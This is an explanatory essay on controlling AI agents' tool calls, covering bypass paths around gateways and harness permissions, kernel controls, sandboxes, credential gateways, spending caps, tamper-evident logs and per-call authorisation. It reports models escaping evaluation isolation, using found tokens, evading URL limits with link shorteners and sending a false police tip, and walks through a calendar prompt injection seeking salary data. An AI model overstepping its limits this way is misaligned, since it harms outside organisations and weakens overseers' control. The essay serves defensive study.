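| 13. Action taken from the model's text | The harness finds an edit in a reply and applies it | Misses | Depends | Misses | Checks |
| 14. Other request to a tool server | The harness reads a document that the server offers | Depends | Depends | Misses | Checks |
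| 15. Request from a tool server to the harness | The server asks the harness to run the model | Misses | Misses | Misses | Checks |

Local tool servers are easy to overlook because they use the same protocol as remote ones. In the Model Context Protocol's setup for local servers, the harness starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. These messages don't cross the network, so a network gateway doesn't receive them unless the team routes them through it.

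Child processes, background processes and scheduled jobs differ in when they act. A check on a shell command covers a child process that finishes within the call, but a background process that the command leaves running can do more an hour later without another check. A scheduled job is even harder to trace because the agent submits only an entry in a file or queue, and a system program unrelated to the harness runs the job.

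A configuration file can also let an agent act after its session ends. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a sandboxed session with write access to Claude Code's configuration can add tool servers, or commands that the harness runs automatically. These run without the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. A team that lists only what the agent can do during a session would miss this path.

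### Five paths that escape every design below the kernel

In the table, a plain gateway checks one path. If the team blocks other exits and routes local servers through the gateway, the gateway checks three paths and the block stops a fourth. The harness's permissions check five, and a control in the kernel could check 13.

Five paths escape all the designs below the kernel, for slightly different reasons:

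- **Direct operations:** the harness's code opens the file or connection itself, so on this analysis there is no separate step at which a permission rule could run.
- **Local helpers:** the message stays on the machine, and the helper performs the action or forwards it.
- **Scheduled jobs:** the work happens later, under a program that the harness did not start.
- **Background processes:** the harness checked the launch, but the process acts again after the call has ended.
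- **Requests from tool servers:** the harness is answering a request, while its checks apply to calls it sends out.

Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions doesn't help with any of these paths. Both controls examine tool calls, so a script left running in the background still passes through neither. A refund call is now checked twice, and the decision about it may be better because the harness can supply the session's context and the gateway can supply the full request.

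Toyoda and colleagues conclude more broadly that combining controls adds information but no coverage. That is true for these five paths but not for some others. For example, harness permissions miss a script's direct connection to the payment provider, but a network rule that blocks other exits stops it. The full table also lists tool calls made inside a tool as missed when permissions and a gateway are combined, even though a gateway alone may check them. It is hard to see how adding permissions would stop the gateway from checking those calls.

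Two of the five need qualification. The paper gives Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of direct operations that no harness rule can inspect, but Anthropic documents permission rules for those tools. Whether direct operations escape inspection by harness rules therefore depends on the harness.

The July 2026 revision of MCP changed how tool servers make requests. Previously, a server could open a request to the harness, for example to put a question to the user. Under the new rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that needs something returns a reply requesting it, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer attached. A gateway that carries the call now also carries the server's question, but it must read replies to check that question. A local server's question still doesn't pass through a gateway. The old behaviour may also persist for a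 while, because Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lets clients and servers fall back to earlier revisions that allowed server-initiated requests. A team should find out which revisions its harness accepts before ruling out this path.

The list follows actions outward from the agent's machine, but a tool server elsewhere can also start actions. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, a practitioner's account, describes a flaw that Microsoft fixed in its Azure MCP Server in March 2026. An attacker could supply a web address where the server expected the name of a cloud resource, and the server would send its own access token to that address. A gateway in front of the server would have passed a call from an authenticated client, and a kernel control on the agent's machine would not have recorded the harmful connection. The article recommends restricting the server's outgoing connections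 and giving it a token that grants access only to what its tools need.

### What a kernel control knows

A kernel control can cover a script, its children and a compiled program because they all need the kernel to touch a file or the network. But it receives little context about the agent's actions. When an agent reads a file, a check in the harness can receive the tool's name, its arguments and the point in the conversation. A kernel control receives only the process and the path it opened, with no tool name, session or stated purpose, and its records also include programs unrelated to the agent. If the shop's agent sent a refund of $40 and then one of $4,000, a kernel control would record the same connection from the harness to the gateway both times. Only the gateway, which receives the full request, could distinguish the amounts.

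*AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a facility for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, to capture both the agent's encrypted traffic with its model and the system calls that follow. Matching the two reveals a probable reason for each system call. AgentSight monitors agents but does not stop them.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use eBPF for enforcement in *ActPlane*. They first measured how much information a kernel rule would need by examining the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. The files contained 1,127 rules about things a computer could observe. Only 26% of these specified everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% relied on knowledge of the project, and 9% on knowledge of the current task. For instance, enforcing "Run the full test suite before committing" requires knowing which command runs the project's tests.

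ActPlane therefore asks the agent to write the rule, since the agent has already read the project, and the kernel enforces it. One such rule blocks "git commit" unless "go test" has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. The kernel program attaches labels to processes and files and passes them on whenever a process starts another or reads a file, so the rule still applies when a script makes the commit. An agent under an attacker's control might write itself useless rules, so ActPlane loads the important ones before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions later but cannot remove the preloaded ones.

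To test this, Zheng and colleagues generated five sessions for each of 38 rules, two that complied and three that broke the rule. The three violations used a direct tool call, a script, and a harmless-looking command that hid the action. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations. Three alternatives that worked on tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of them, and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane also made errors on 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, nearly always because a rule was too broad. The slowdown was modest, at 1.9% on replayed agent work with 32 rules and at most 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules.

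In a separate benchmark of workplace tasks, an unprotected agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these cases. Some of the other 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to evaluate. Others were uploads or database changes inside a separate service. A suitable rule existed for those, but they happened where ActPlane had no *hook* (a point in the kernel where its program runs). ActPlane would be unable to stop a refund recorded in the payment company's database for the same reason.

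### What the controls covered when run

A control in the kernel could check 13 paths if it had a hook for each one. Toyoda and colleagues also measured which paths real controls checked. They ran all eight designs with Pi, an agent harness, and repeated the plain gateway design with a second harness, OpenClaw. The gateway came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was ActPlane.

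Each run used the same 15 actions, which are separate from the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. The test program fed recorded actions to the harness, with no model choosing them, so that every design handled the same work.

The test program checked each control's log against the record kept by Tracee, an independent kernel sensor, and counted a refusal only if Tracee had not recorded the refused action. Before each run, the program also attempted one action that the policy had to refuse, and began the run only after the control had refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that had started but was not yet enforcing anything would have appeared to have poor coverage.

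The results matched the table for the kinds of action tested. The plain gateway checked only remote tool calls. Tracee confirmed that blocking other outbound routes stopped the two direct network actions. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

ActPlane allowed six of the 15 actions, denied one and missed eight. It denied a new process by killing it at launch. It missed all seven tool calls, for which it had no suitable hook. The eighth miss was a network message sent over UDP, which needs no prior connection. ActPlane's documentation already listed this UDP gap.

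The kernel control checked seven actions, and the permissions and gateway together checked a different seven. If we add up the separate runs, all three controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, and blocking other exits should have stopped the UDP message. That total is a projection, but it is a good argument for pairing a control on tool calls with one in the operating system.

The 15 measured actions used only four of the table's 15 paths: direct operations, direct connections, remote tool servers and local servers over pipes. The rest of the table, including every "depends", is based on analysis. "Checked" means only that a control evaluated the action, so a gateway with a rule that allows every refund would score as well as one with a sensible limit. A single denial is also little evidence of how well ActPlane would withstand an attacker.

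The counts also don't measure risk. If the shop's agent has no shell and nowhere to run its own code, most of the 15 paths disappear, and a gateway that checks one path may be checking the one that matters. But a coding agent needs many of the other paths to do its job.

### A coverage test for a deployed agent

A team can use the main idea of these experiments without building the whole apparatus. It can attempt an action the control must refuse, then look for the effect in a record that neither the agent nor the control writes. The shop could test its ban on contacting unknown hosts as follows.

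1. List which of the 15 paths exist in the deployment, and remove any that the agent doesn't need.
2. Set up a web server that the shop owns but has not approved as a destination, and keep its log out of the agent's reach.
3. Contact the server from an ordinary machine to confirm that the log works. An empty log means nothing if the server was never listening.
4. Make the agent's harness attempt the contact by each path that can carry it, with a different code word each time: a tool call, a script, a background process that waits ten minutes, a scheduled job, a sub-agent.
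5. Wait until the delayed attempts have had time to run, then compare the control's log with the server's.

| Control's log | Server's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No contact | The control checked this path and the refusal held |
| Refusal | Contact | The refusal did not work |
| Approval | Contact | The control covers the path, but its rule is wrong |
| No entry | Contact | The action bypassed the control |
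| No entry | No contact | Another barrier stopped it, or the attempt never happened |

The last row needs follow-up because a language model may not make the attempt. Replaying a recorded tool call avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, the team should find evidence that the harness issued the call.

The attempt must also start where the agent's own actions start. Anthropic advises users to test Claude Code's sandbox by asking Claude to run the command, because a command the user types into the same program usually runs outside the sandbox. A user who typed it could see it succeed and wrongly conclude that the sandbox was off.

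Paths with no network traffic need to be tested with a different forbidden action. For example, a tester could try to write a marked file to a protected folder, then look for it from another account. To test a limit on refunds, the shop could request a $201 refund on a test order, then check the payment database. A tool that only does arithmetic in memory leaves no outside effect to look for, so this method can't test it.

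Controls can disappear without an obvious error, so there is good reason to repeat the test after every change to the kernel, the harness or the tool servers. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start, though a setting makes it exit instead. Anthropic's separate tool for sandboxing a whole process starts with built-in defaults if the settings file is missing, and Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. ActPlane's kernel programs loaded on one version of the Linux kernel and failed on the others that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine system update could remove the control.

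## Limits that infrastructure can impose without knowing the task

Some limits need so little information about an agent's work that one team can set them for every agent in a company. They matter most when an agent behaves as badly as it can. Suppose an attacker has used text to take over the shop's refund agent, and now chooses every tool call and can run any code the agent could run. The attacker has not broken into the gateway, the payment service or the operating system. Six common limits still guarantee something in that case.

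| Limit | Fact it needs | What still holds | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files and processes the agent may use | Everything outside stays out of reach | Read or damage whatever is inside |
| Network closed by default | The approved destinations | No direct contact with other hosts | Send anything to an approved host |
| Credentials kept outside the agent | Which agent is calling, and which credential the call needs | The attacker cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere | Make any call the gateway allows that agent |
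| Tools hidden by role | The agent's role, and the tools for each role | No calls to other roles' tools | Misuse the role's own tools |
| Caps on spending and rate | A running total and a maximum | Losses stay below a known amount | Cause losses up to that amount |
| Log outside the agent's reach | The call and its time | A record of each logged call survives | Anything the other limits allow |

These guarantees hold only if the limit covers every path to the action and someone has configured it correctly.

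### Sandboxes and closed networks

A sandbox blocks anything that is not on its allowlist. Stronger sandboxes run the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not immediately expose the host. The safest network allowlist starts empty, and the refund agent needs only the gateway's address added to it.

Anthropic's tests of its own models show how much can depend on that list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company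 says*, Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A closed network would have blocked all four intrusions without any judgment about what the models believed or intended, so the incidents are good evidence for this blunt control. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first, the evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. That separation held and protected Anthropic and its customers, but it didn't protect the organisations that the models reached through the open connection.

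The statement in the prompt may even have made things worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that a model that believed it had no internet access may have doubted that the systems it saw were real. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than describe the environment. It also admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now tells evaluators to use a sandbox with no outside connection except to the model's own API, and to check the configuration before every evaluation. They are also told to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Even a correct configuration can fail, as it did when the OpenAI models broke out of isolation in July through an unknown vulnerability.

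An agent can't work on a closed network if its task requires the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases from its internal evaluations and its own use of the models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and reached paid data with access tokens they had found. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

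In one of these cases, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but had no rule about submitting forms. A list of approved hosts can't block form submissions on a site while allowing the model to read its pages. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could do this, although some websites change records in response to an ordinary page request. Such restrictions are easy to get wrong. For example, Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions, and several models got around the limit with link shorteners.

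### Credentials the agent never holds

A credential is a key or token that makes a service accept a request. Companies often copy credentials into each agent's configuration file, so anyone who obtains the file also obtains the credentials. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that avoids this. The agent sends the gateway its own key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. If the profile permits the call, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request. If not, the gateway logs the attempt and returns an error.

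The gateway can keep the payment key from the refund agent without knowing anything about kettles. An attacker who controls the agent can still request refunds through the gateway, but cannot steal the payment key and use it later from another machine. The shop can cut the agent off by revoking its gateway key.

That key is itself a credential that can be stolen. By default, a key with no profile attached lets the caller name any profile in a request header, so someone who stole such a key from the refund agent could choose the profile with the most tools. Attaching the key to one profile limits the thief to that profile's tools.

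A gateway can withhold only the credentials its owner has put in it, so keeping the shop's credentials there does not stop the agent from finding other people's. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers.

### The hop that MCP authorization covers

The July 2026 revision of MCP includes rules for credentials between the agent's side and a tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. An authorization server issues an access token, the client in the harness presents it, and the tool server checks it. Deployments may leave authorization out altogether, but those that follow the specification must meet several requirements:

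- The client sends the token with every HTTP request.
- When requesting a token, the client names the tool server it is for. That server must reject tokens meant for anyone else.
- If the authorization server's reply identifies its issuer, the client compares that with the issuer it expected and rejects a mismatch.
- A tool server that calls another service must use a separate token there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to forward the client's token.

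Most of this predates July. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements, including the issuer check, and notes that earlier versions already had the main OAuth mechanisms.

For the refund, the rules cover the connection from the harness to the refund tool server, but not the one from that server to the payment company. A token that permits only small refunds therefore doesn't limit what the tool server's payment key can do. The rules also don't cover local servers that communicate over pipes. These servers should take their credentials from their environment, where a script running under the same user account may be able to read them.

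The ban on forwarding tokens and the check on the intended server are most useful against a malicious tool server, because they stop it from reusing the refund agent's token at another server that follows the rules. They help much less if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent's requests then carry a valid token. Giving tokens a short lifetime limits how long a stolen one works.

### Hiding tools by role

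The shop might also run an agent that analyses sales. That agent has no reason to issue refunds, so the shop could either tell it not to or remove the refund tool from its list. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared these options.

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, with a label such as "payments" or "analytics" on each. He then wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. A quarter asked for the forbidden operation outright and a quarter implied it. Another quarter claimed special authority, and the rest began with a harmless request that led to a forbidden one. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools per task, under three conditions:

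- **Unrestricted:** the model saw permitted and forbidden tools, with no guidance.
- **Prompt:** the model saw the same tools, but its instructions named every permitted tool and forbade the rest.
- **Proxy:** an MCP proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list.

The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and looks up the permitted labels in a policy file. It checks again when a call arrives, because a model can invent a tool name or copy one from an attacker's text.

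| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, unrestricted | With the prompt | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In one task, someone claiming to be the CFO demanded an urgent $5,000 refund from an analytics agent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the Stripe refund tool. Across the 50 tasks in which someone claimed authority, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without restrictions and 22% with the prompt.

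The proxy's zeros follow from its design, since a model cannot select a tool missing from its list. The prompt's failure rates were measured, but they probably overstate the problem for some models because Uppala required a tool call in every task. In a separate test that allowed the models to decline, he gave each one 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt limiting tool use, Claude Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's result may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it completed fewer than 20% of ordinary requests under any condition. All three are also small, older models, and newer ones may follow a written list better.

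Even if the prompt scored better, the model could still ignore it, and the shop would have to test each new model. The prompt would also be expensive with many tools. Uppala estimates that a list for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

The proxy's processing took 1.5 milliseconds at the median and 4.4 at the 99th percentile, across 1,000 requests for the tool list on a single machine. The median round trip was 2.8 milliseconds. A busy network would add to the round trip, but a model typically takes at least half a second to reply.

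Hiding tools can affect ordinary work differently from one model to another. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded 77.9% of the time with the prompt and 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused no permitted calls, so these differences came from how the models acted when given a shorter list of tools. When a request needed a tool that the proxy had hidden, Llama called another tool 71% of the time. Such calls stay within the agent's role but can still be mistakes.

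Uppala excludes stolen signing keys, malicious tool descriptions and handovers to agents with broader permissions. A more basic limitation is that the refund agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so the infrastructure cannot simply block that tool.

### Authorising each action as it happens

A role determines which tools an agent may use, but the shop may also want a decision on each call. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a design from January, requires one before any action with an outside effect:

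1. Software rewrites the proposed call in a standard form. Two calls that differ only in the order of their fields become identical. The software then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the result.
2. A policy engine considers the action, the current policy and the current state of the system. It permits the action, refuses it or defers it to a person.
3. The engine logs the decision and issues a signed *artifact*, a digital permit tied to that fingerprint, policy version and state.
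4. The program that carries out actions refuses to run any that lack a valid permit.

In Faramesh, the same action, policy and state always produce the same decision. If the engine fails or cannot find a policy, the action does not run. In 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, Faramesh refused or deferred every action. On one Apple M1 computer, the median decision time was 2.2 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 9.6 milliseconds.

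Fatmi also sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. This would help the shop if its harness retried a refund after a timeout. But if a customer buys two identical mugs in one order and reports them broken on different days, the two refund calls might be identical and both legitimate. Someone who knows how the shop records its orders has to decide which field distinguishes the two calls.

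None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool without a permit succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the coverage of 0.9993 that Fatmi reports in normal operation. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that run without a valid permit, so taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test.

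All these tests used executors built to require permits. An outside payment company would not require one, so the shop would have to keep the payment key in a service of its own that requires permits. A gateway with the only copy of that key ties execution to authorisation, which Fatmi argues gateways cannot do. The signed permit is still useful when the decision and the action happen on different machines, and it becomes invalid if the policy or state changes in between.

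Faramesh deliberately does not check whether the agent understood the request. A policy based on amounts would therefore permit the mistaken refund on order 4471. The shop could include its order records in the state, but then the decision would depend on facts from the application.

### What a daily cap guarantees

A cap needs only a maximum and a count that the agent cannot reset. Suppose the gateway refuses refunds above $200 and allows 50 a day. The shop can then lose at most $10,000 a day through the gateway (50 × $200), whatever happens to the model. But all 50 refunds could still be wrong. Fifty repeats of the $40 mistake on order 4471 would send $2,000 to strangers without exceeding either limit.

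The total loss also depends on how long nobody notices. If an attack begins on Friday evening and continues at the maximum rate for three days, it costs $30,000. The bound also depends on how the gateway counts:

- If each agent has its own count, an attacker who can start five agents can take $50,000 a day. A single count for the payment account prevents this.
- If the count resets at midnight, the attacker can send 50 refunds just before and 50 just after, for $20,000 within minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this.
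- If the gateway updates the count only after each refund finishes, several simultaneous calls may all find one place left. The gateway should reserve the place before it forwards the call.

A cap on the total amount refunded each day is often better than a cap on the number of refunds. If genuine refunds usually come to $2,000 a day, a $3,000 limit cuts the worst-case loss by 70% and rarely blocks a genuine refund. But either cap lets an attacker use up the allowance in the morning, so that real customers get no refunds in the afternoon.

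Caps work poorly for harm that a single action can cause. CBS News reports that the session in the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents ended only when the model reached its usage limit. By then it had read someone's personal information.

### Logs that the agent cannot alter

A gateway can log every call without interpreting its contents. If the log is outside the agent's sandbox and the agent has no credential for it, an attacker who takes over the agent cannot erase the records. Faramesh adds a *hash chain*, in which each record includes the previous record's fingerprint. Changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the later fingerprints, so the shop should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

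A log by itself doesn't prevent anything, and finding the important entries can take a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, but later discovered that it had missed a set with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

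Anthropic discovered the false police tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it on July 18. If the shop took that long to notice an attack on its refund agent, it could lose up to $720,000 even with the $10,000 daily cap.

Logs also create a new store of sensitive data. The demonstration setup for Tuskira's gateway saves the text that agents exchange with their models, up to 1 MiB per request or response, unless the operator turns this off. At the shop, that text would include customers' names, addresses and complaints.

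### When an application needs an exception

A shared limit also applies to applications that have good reason to exceed it. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline after restricting internet access. The restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It seems reasonable given that models had sent forms to real agencies, but it also affects evaluations that caused no trouble.

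Exceptions can also remain after they are no longer needed. Tuskira's gateway normally refuses connections to private network addresses, but its sample configuration allows connections to the host machine for local testing. Tuskira tells users to remove that exception on any shared system, but a team that copies the sample and forgets the instruction will leave the exception in place.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can refuse a call and list the *scopes*, or named permissions, that the token lacks. The client should then ask the authorization server for a new token, requesting its earlier scopes along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Over a long task, an agent can therefore accumulate permissions that it needed only once. To limit this, the shop could start each new case with a fresh, narrow token.

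Suppose the shop recalls its kettle and expects 300 extra refunds in a day. Under the usual cap of 50, some customers would wait almost a week. Raising the cap to 350 would clear the queue but raise the possible daily loss to $70,000. The shop could instead add a one-day allowance of 300 refunds of up to $50 each, the kettle's list price. The possible loss would then be $25,000, including the usual $10,000.

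A manager should approve the allowance through an account the agent cannot use, and the allowance should expire automatically. The gateway can enforce it using only the amount and the date. To restrict it to people who bought the kettle, the gateway would also need a list from the shop's order records.

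## What different enforcement points know about a tool call

A list of kettle buyers is easy to give to a gateway, but other facts are harder to list, such as what the user asked for and which document led the agent to make the call.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point, then follow one malicious request through an agent system. Their paper reviews other people's work, and they constructed the request to illustrate the consequences of each placement, so it provides no failure rates.

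### Six places to judge a call

The *orchestrator* in the table is the part of the harness that keeps track of the plan and hands work to sub-agents.

| Enforcement point | Facts available there | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool, its description and its arguments | Calls to irrelevant tools, or with plainly bad arguments | The agent reaches the tool by a path that skips the guard |
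| In the orchestrator | The task, the earlier steps and the sub-agents' calls | Calls that don't fit the task or the steps before them | It covers only one vendor's framework |
| Around the tool | The tool and its full arguments | Arguments that break a fixed rule | The tool has side effects that its arguments don't reveal |
| At the gateway | The endpoint, the method and the contents of the access token | Calls that the token or the resource's policy does not cover | The task, and any influence from untrusted text, may be missing |
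| At the operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Effects on the host machine | A permitted connection can carry a harmful request |
| In the service | The operation and the record it affects | The operation itself, whichever route the call took | Often only the credential's holder is identifiable |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares an operating system running an agent to one running a web browser. The operating system can control which folders the browser writes to, but the browser has to decide which cookies go to which website.

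### A calendar invitation that asks for salary data

In the example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside address. In a system with every check in place, the following happens:

1. The system turns the user's request into permission to read this week's calendar and nothing else.
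2. The assistant lists the meetings, which the permission covers.
3. The invitations come back, and the system marks their text as untrusted.
4. The assistant tries to look up the salary in the HR system. The check refuses, because the permission doesn't cover HR and untrusted text prompted the call.
5. The assistant tries to send the email. The check refuses again, because nobody granted permission to send anything and untrusted text may not trigger an outgoing message.
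6. The system logs the decision.
7. The user reads an account of the refusal and can uphold it, approve the message once or narrow what it may contain.

Neither refusal depends on recognising the sentence as an attack, so rewording it would not help the attacker.

Suppose the assistant has already obtained the salary, and only one check runs before the email is sent. A guard beside the model has the tool's name and the outside address, so it can block the call. But unless another component supplies the marks from step 3, it can't determine that the address came from an invitation. A sub-agent that calls the email tool directly would also bypass this guard. A wrapper around the email tool reliably receives the address and can enforce a rule such as "internal recipients only," but it can't distinguish this message from an external one that the user requested.

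Surapani and colleagues give no verdict for the operating system. A sandbox at that level would presumably record a connection to the mail service, as it would for any other email. The mail service receives a valid request from an account that is allowed to send mail, so on those facts it would accept the request.

Only a guard in the orchestrator, which has the task and the marks from step 3, can refuse this message for the right reason. The mail service can stop calls that bypass the orchestrator and its guard, but only if it requires evidence that the orchestrator approved each call, perhaps a signed permit like the one in Fatmi's design.

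Suppose the user had also asked the assistant to email a meeting summary to an outside client. That email and the attacker's would reach the gateway with the same valid token, the same method and an external address. A rule based on those three facts cannot distinguish the two emails, so the gateway must either block all external email or allow the one that leaks the salary.

More detailed rules would help with this attack but would create other mistakes. Allowing only known partners would block the attacker's address, but also the first message to any new client. Scanning for salary figures would block the attack, but also a message from a user who wants her bank to have them for a mortgage application. Whether she wanted the message sent depends on her request, which isn't in the message.

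### How far the trade-off holds

The salary example fits the trade-off that Surapani and colleagues propose between task context and power to enforce. The trade-off is a useful first guess, but a poor way to rank a system's checks, because their comparison contains exceptions to it.

The guard beside the model has less of the task's history than the orchestrator, and Surapani and colleagues rate it as weak at following work across several steps unless another component supplies that history. Services also have their own data, such as earlier refunds on an order.

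How hard a check is to bypass depends more on what other routes the agent has to the same action than on the check's distance from the model. A wrapper that holds the only copy of the email credential is hard to bypass, even though it sits close to the agent. A kernel control is hard to bypass only where it has a hook, as ActPlane's missed tool calls showed.

Designers can also pass information from one enforcement point to another. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating layer for agents that translates a task's permissions into limits on system calls, so a script started by a tool would face limits based on the task. Because this is a design proposal, it does not show how much access to the user's request improves a check.

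### Giving the check the user's request

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured something close to the salary example. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the task needs, any argument values the request fixes, and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, which takes about six millionths of a second.

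In one test, a user asked who else was invited to a networking event. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the unprotected agent followed it. When the check was enabled, it blocked the email because the plan contained only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit replayed logged runs of an older agent, GPT-4o, on 76 tasks. The full check cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version ignored the order of steps and let the agent look up the user's own data freely. It allowed 4.3% of attacks to succeed and flagged at least one call in 27.6% of harmless tasks. Having a second model review the flagged calls reduced that share to 21.1% without releasing any harmful call.

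The looser version would probably let the assistant look up the salary and then stop the email, which is reasonable if the only danger is disclosure to outsiders. These results assume that a blocked agent doesn't find a way around the block. A live trial couldn't test that assumption because the attacks never worked on the current agent Shavit tried. A simpler filter, in which a model chooses the permitted tools in advance, limited attack success to 6.5% with no loss on harmless tasks, so the extra detail in the plan improved results by only a few points.

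A check also has to use the evidence it receives. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping an operation fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a delegation is active but not after someone revokes it. Half of the 160 test cases were permitted and half were forbidden. A content-safety filter allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, since a refund looks equally harmless with or without permission. Two other reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly.

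On 1,215 harder requests drawn from existing access-control systems, the two reviewers, Qwen and Safeguard, were right 99.1% and 84.2% of the time. Safeguard did worse mostly because it refused legitimate requests. Adding it as a second check after Qwen prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. A second check can therefore make a system worse for its users while hardly improving its safety.

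Jing and colleagues also found that a call can be blocked without the reviewer having judged it. When they asked a smaller model for a structured review, it gave no usable decision in at least 117 of the 160 cases. The system blocked all of those operations, so counting blocked attacks would have made the reviewer look very effective.

More context can make a check less reliable if an attacker or the agent wrote some of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's riskier tool calls. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results, which could contain planted instructions, or the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. It did worse on a test of overeager actions when Anthropic added the results and explanations back. When Anthropic removed the user's messages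 instead, the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had approved. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

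At the shop, a similar classifier could compare the order number in the customer's message, 4417, with the one in the refund call, 4471. If she mentioned only "my kettle," the agent would have to look up the number, and the classifier would have nothing to compare it with.

### Approval by a person

The user usually knows better than any software what she meant. Asking her to approve a call makes use of that knowledge, provided that the request gives her enough information to judge the call instead of just asking "Allow this action?"

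Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it and the permission the user originally gave. For the salary email, the request could show that the assistant is trying to send her salary to an outside address, that the instruction came from a meeting invitation, and that she had asked only for a summary. Tracing the instruction to the invitation requires source labels, which record where data came from. She should also be able to edit the message or approve it for this one time.

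Who receives the approval request matters because the customer can confirm what she wants, but only the shop can agree to pay for it. A clerk who sees the customer's message next to the proposed refund could notice that the order numbers differ, but one who sees only "Refund $40 on order 4471?" would have no reason to object.

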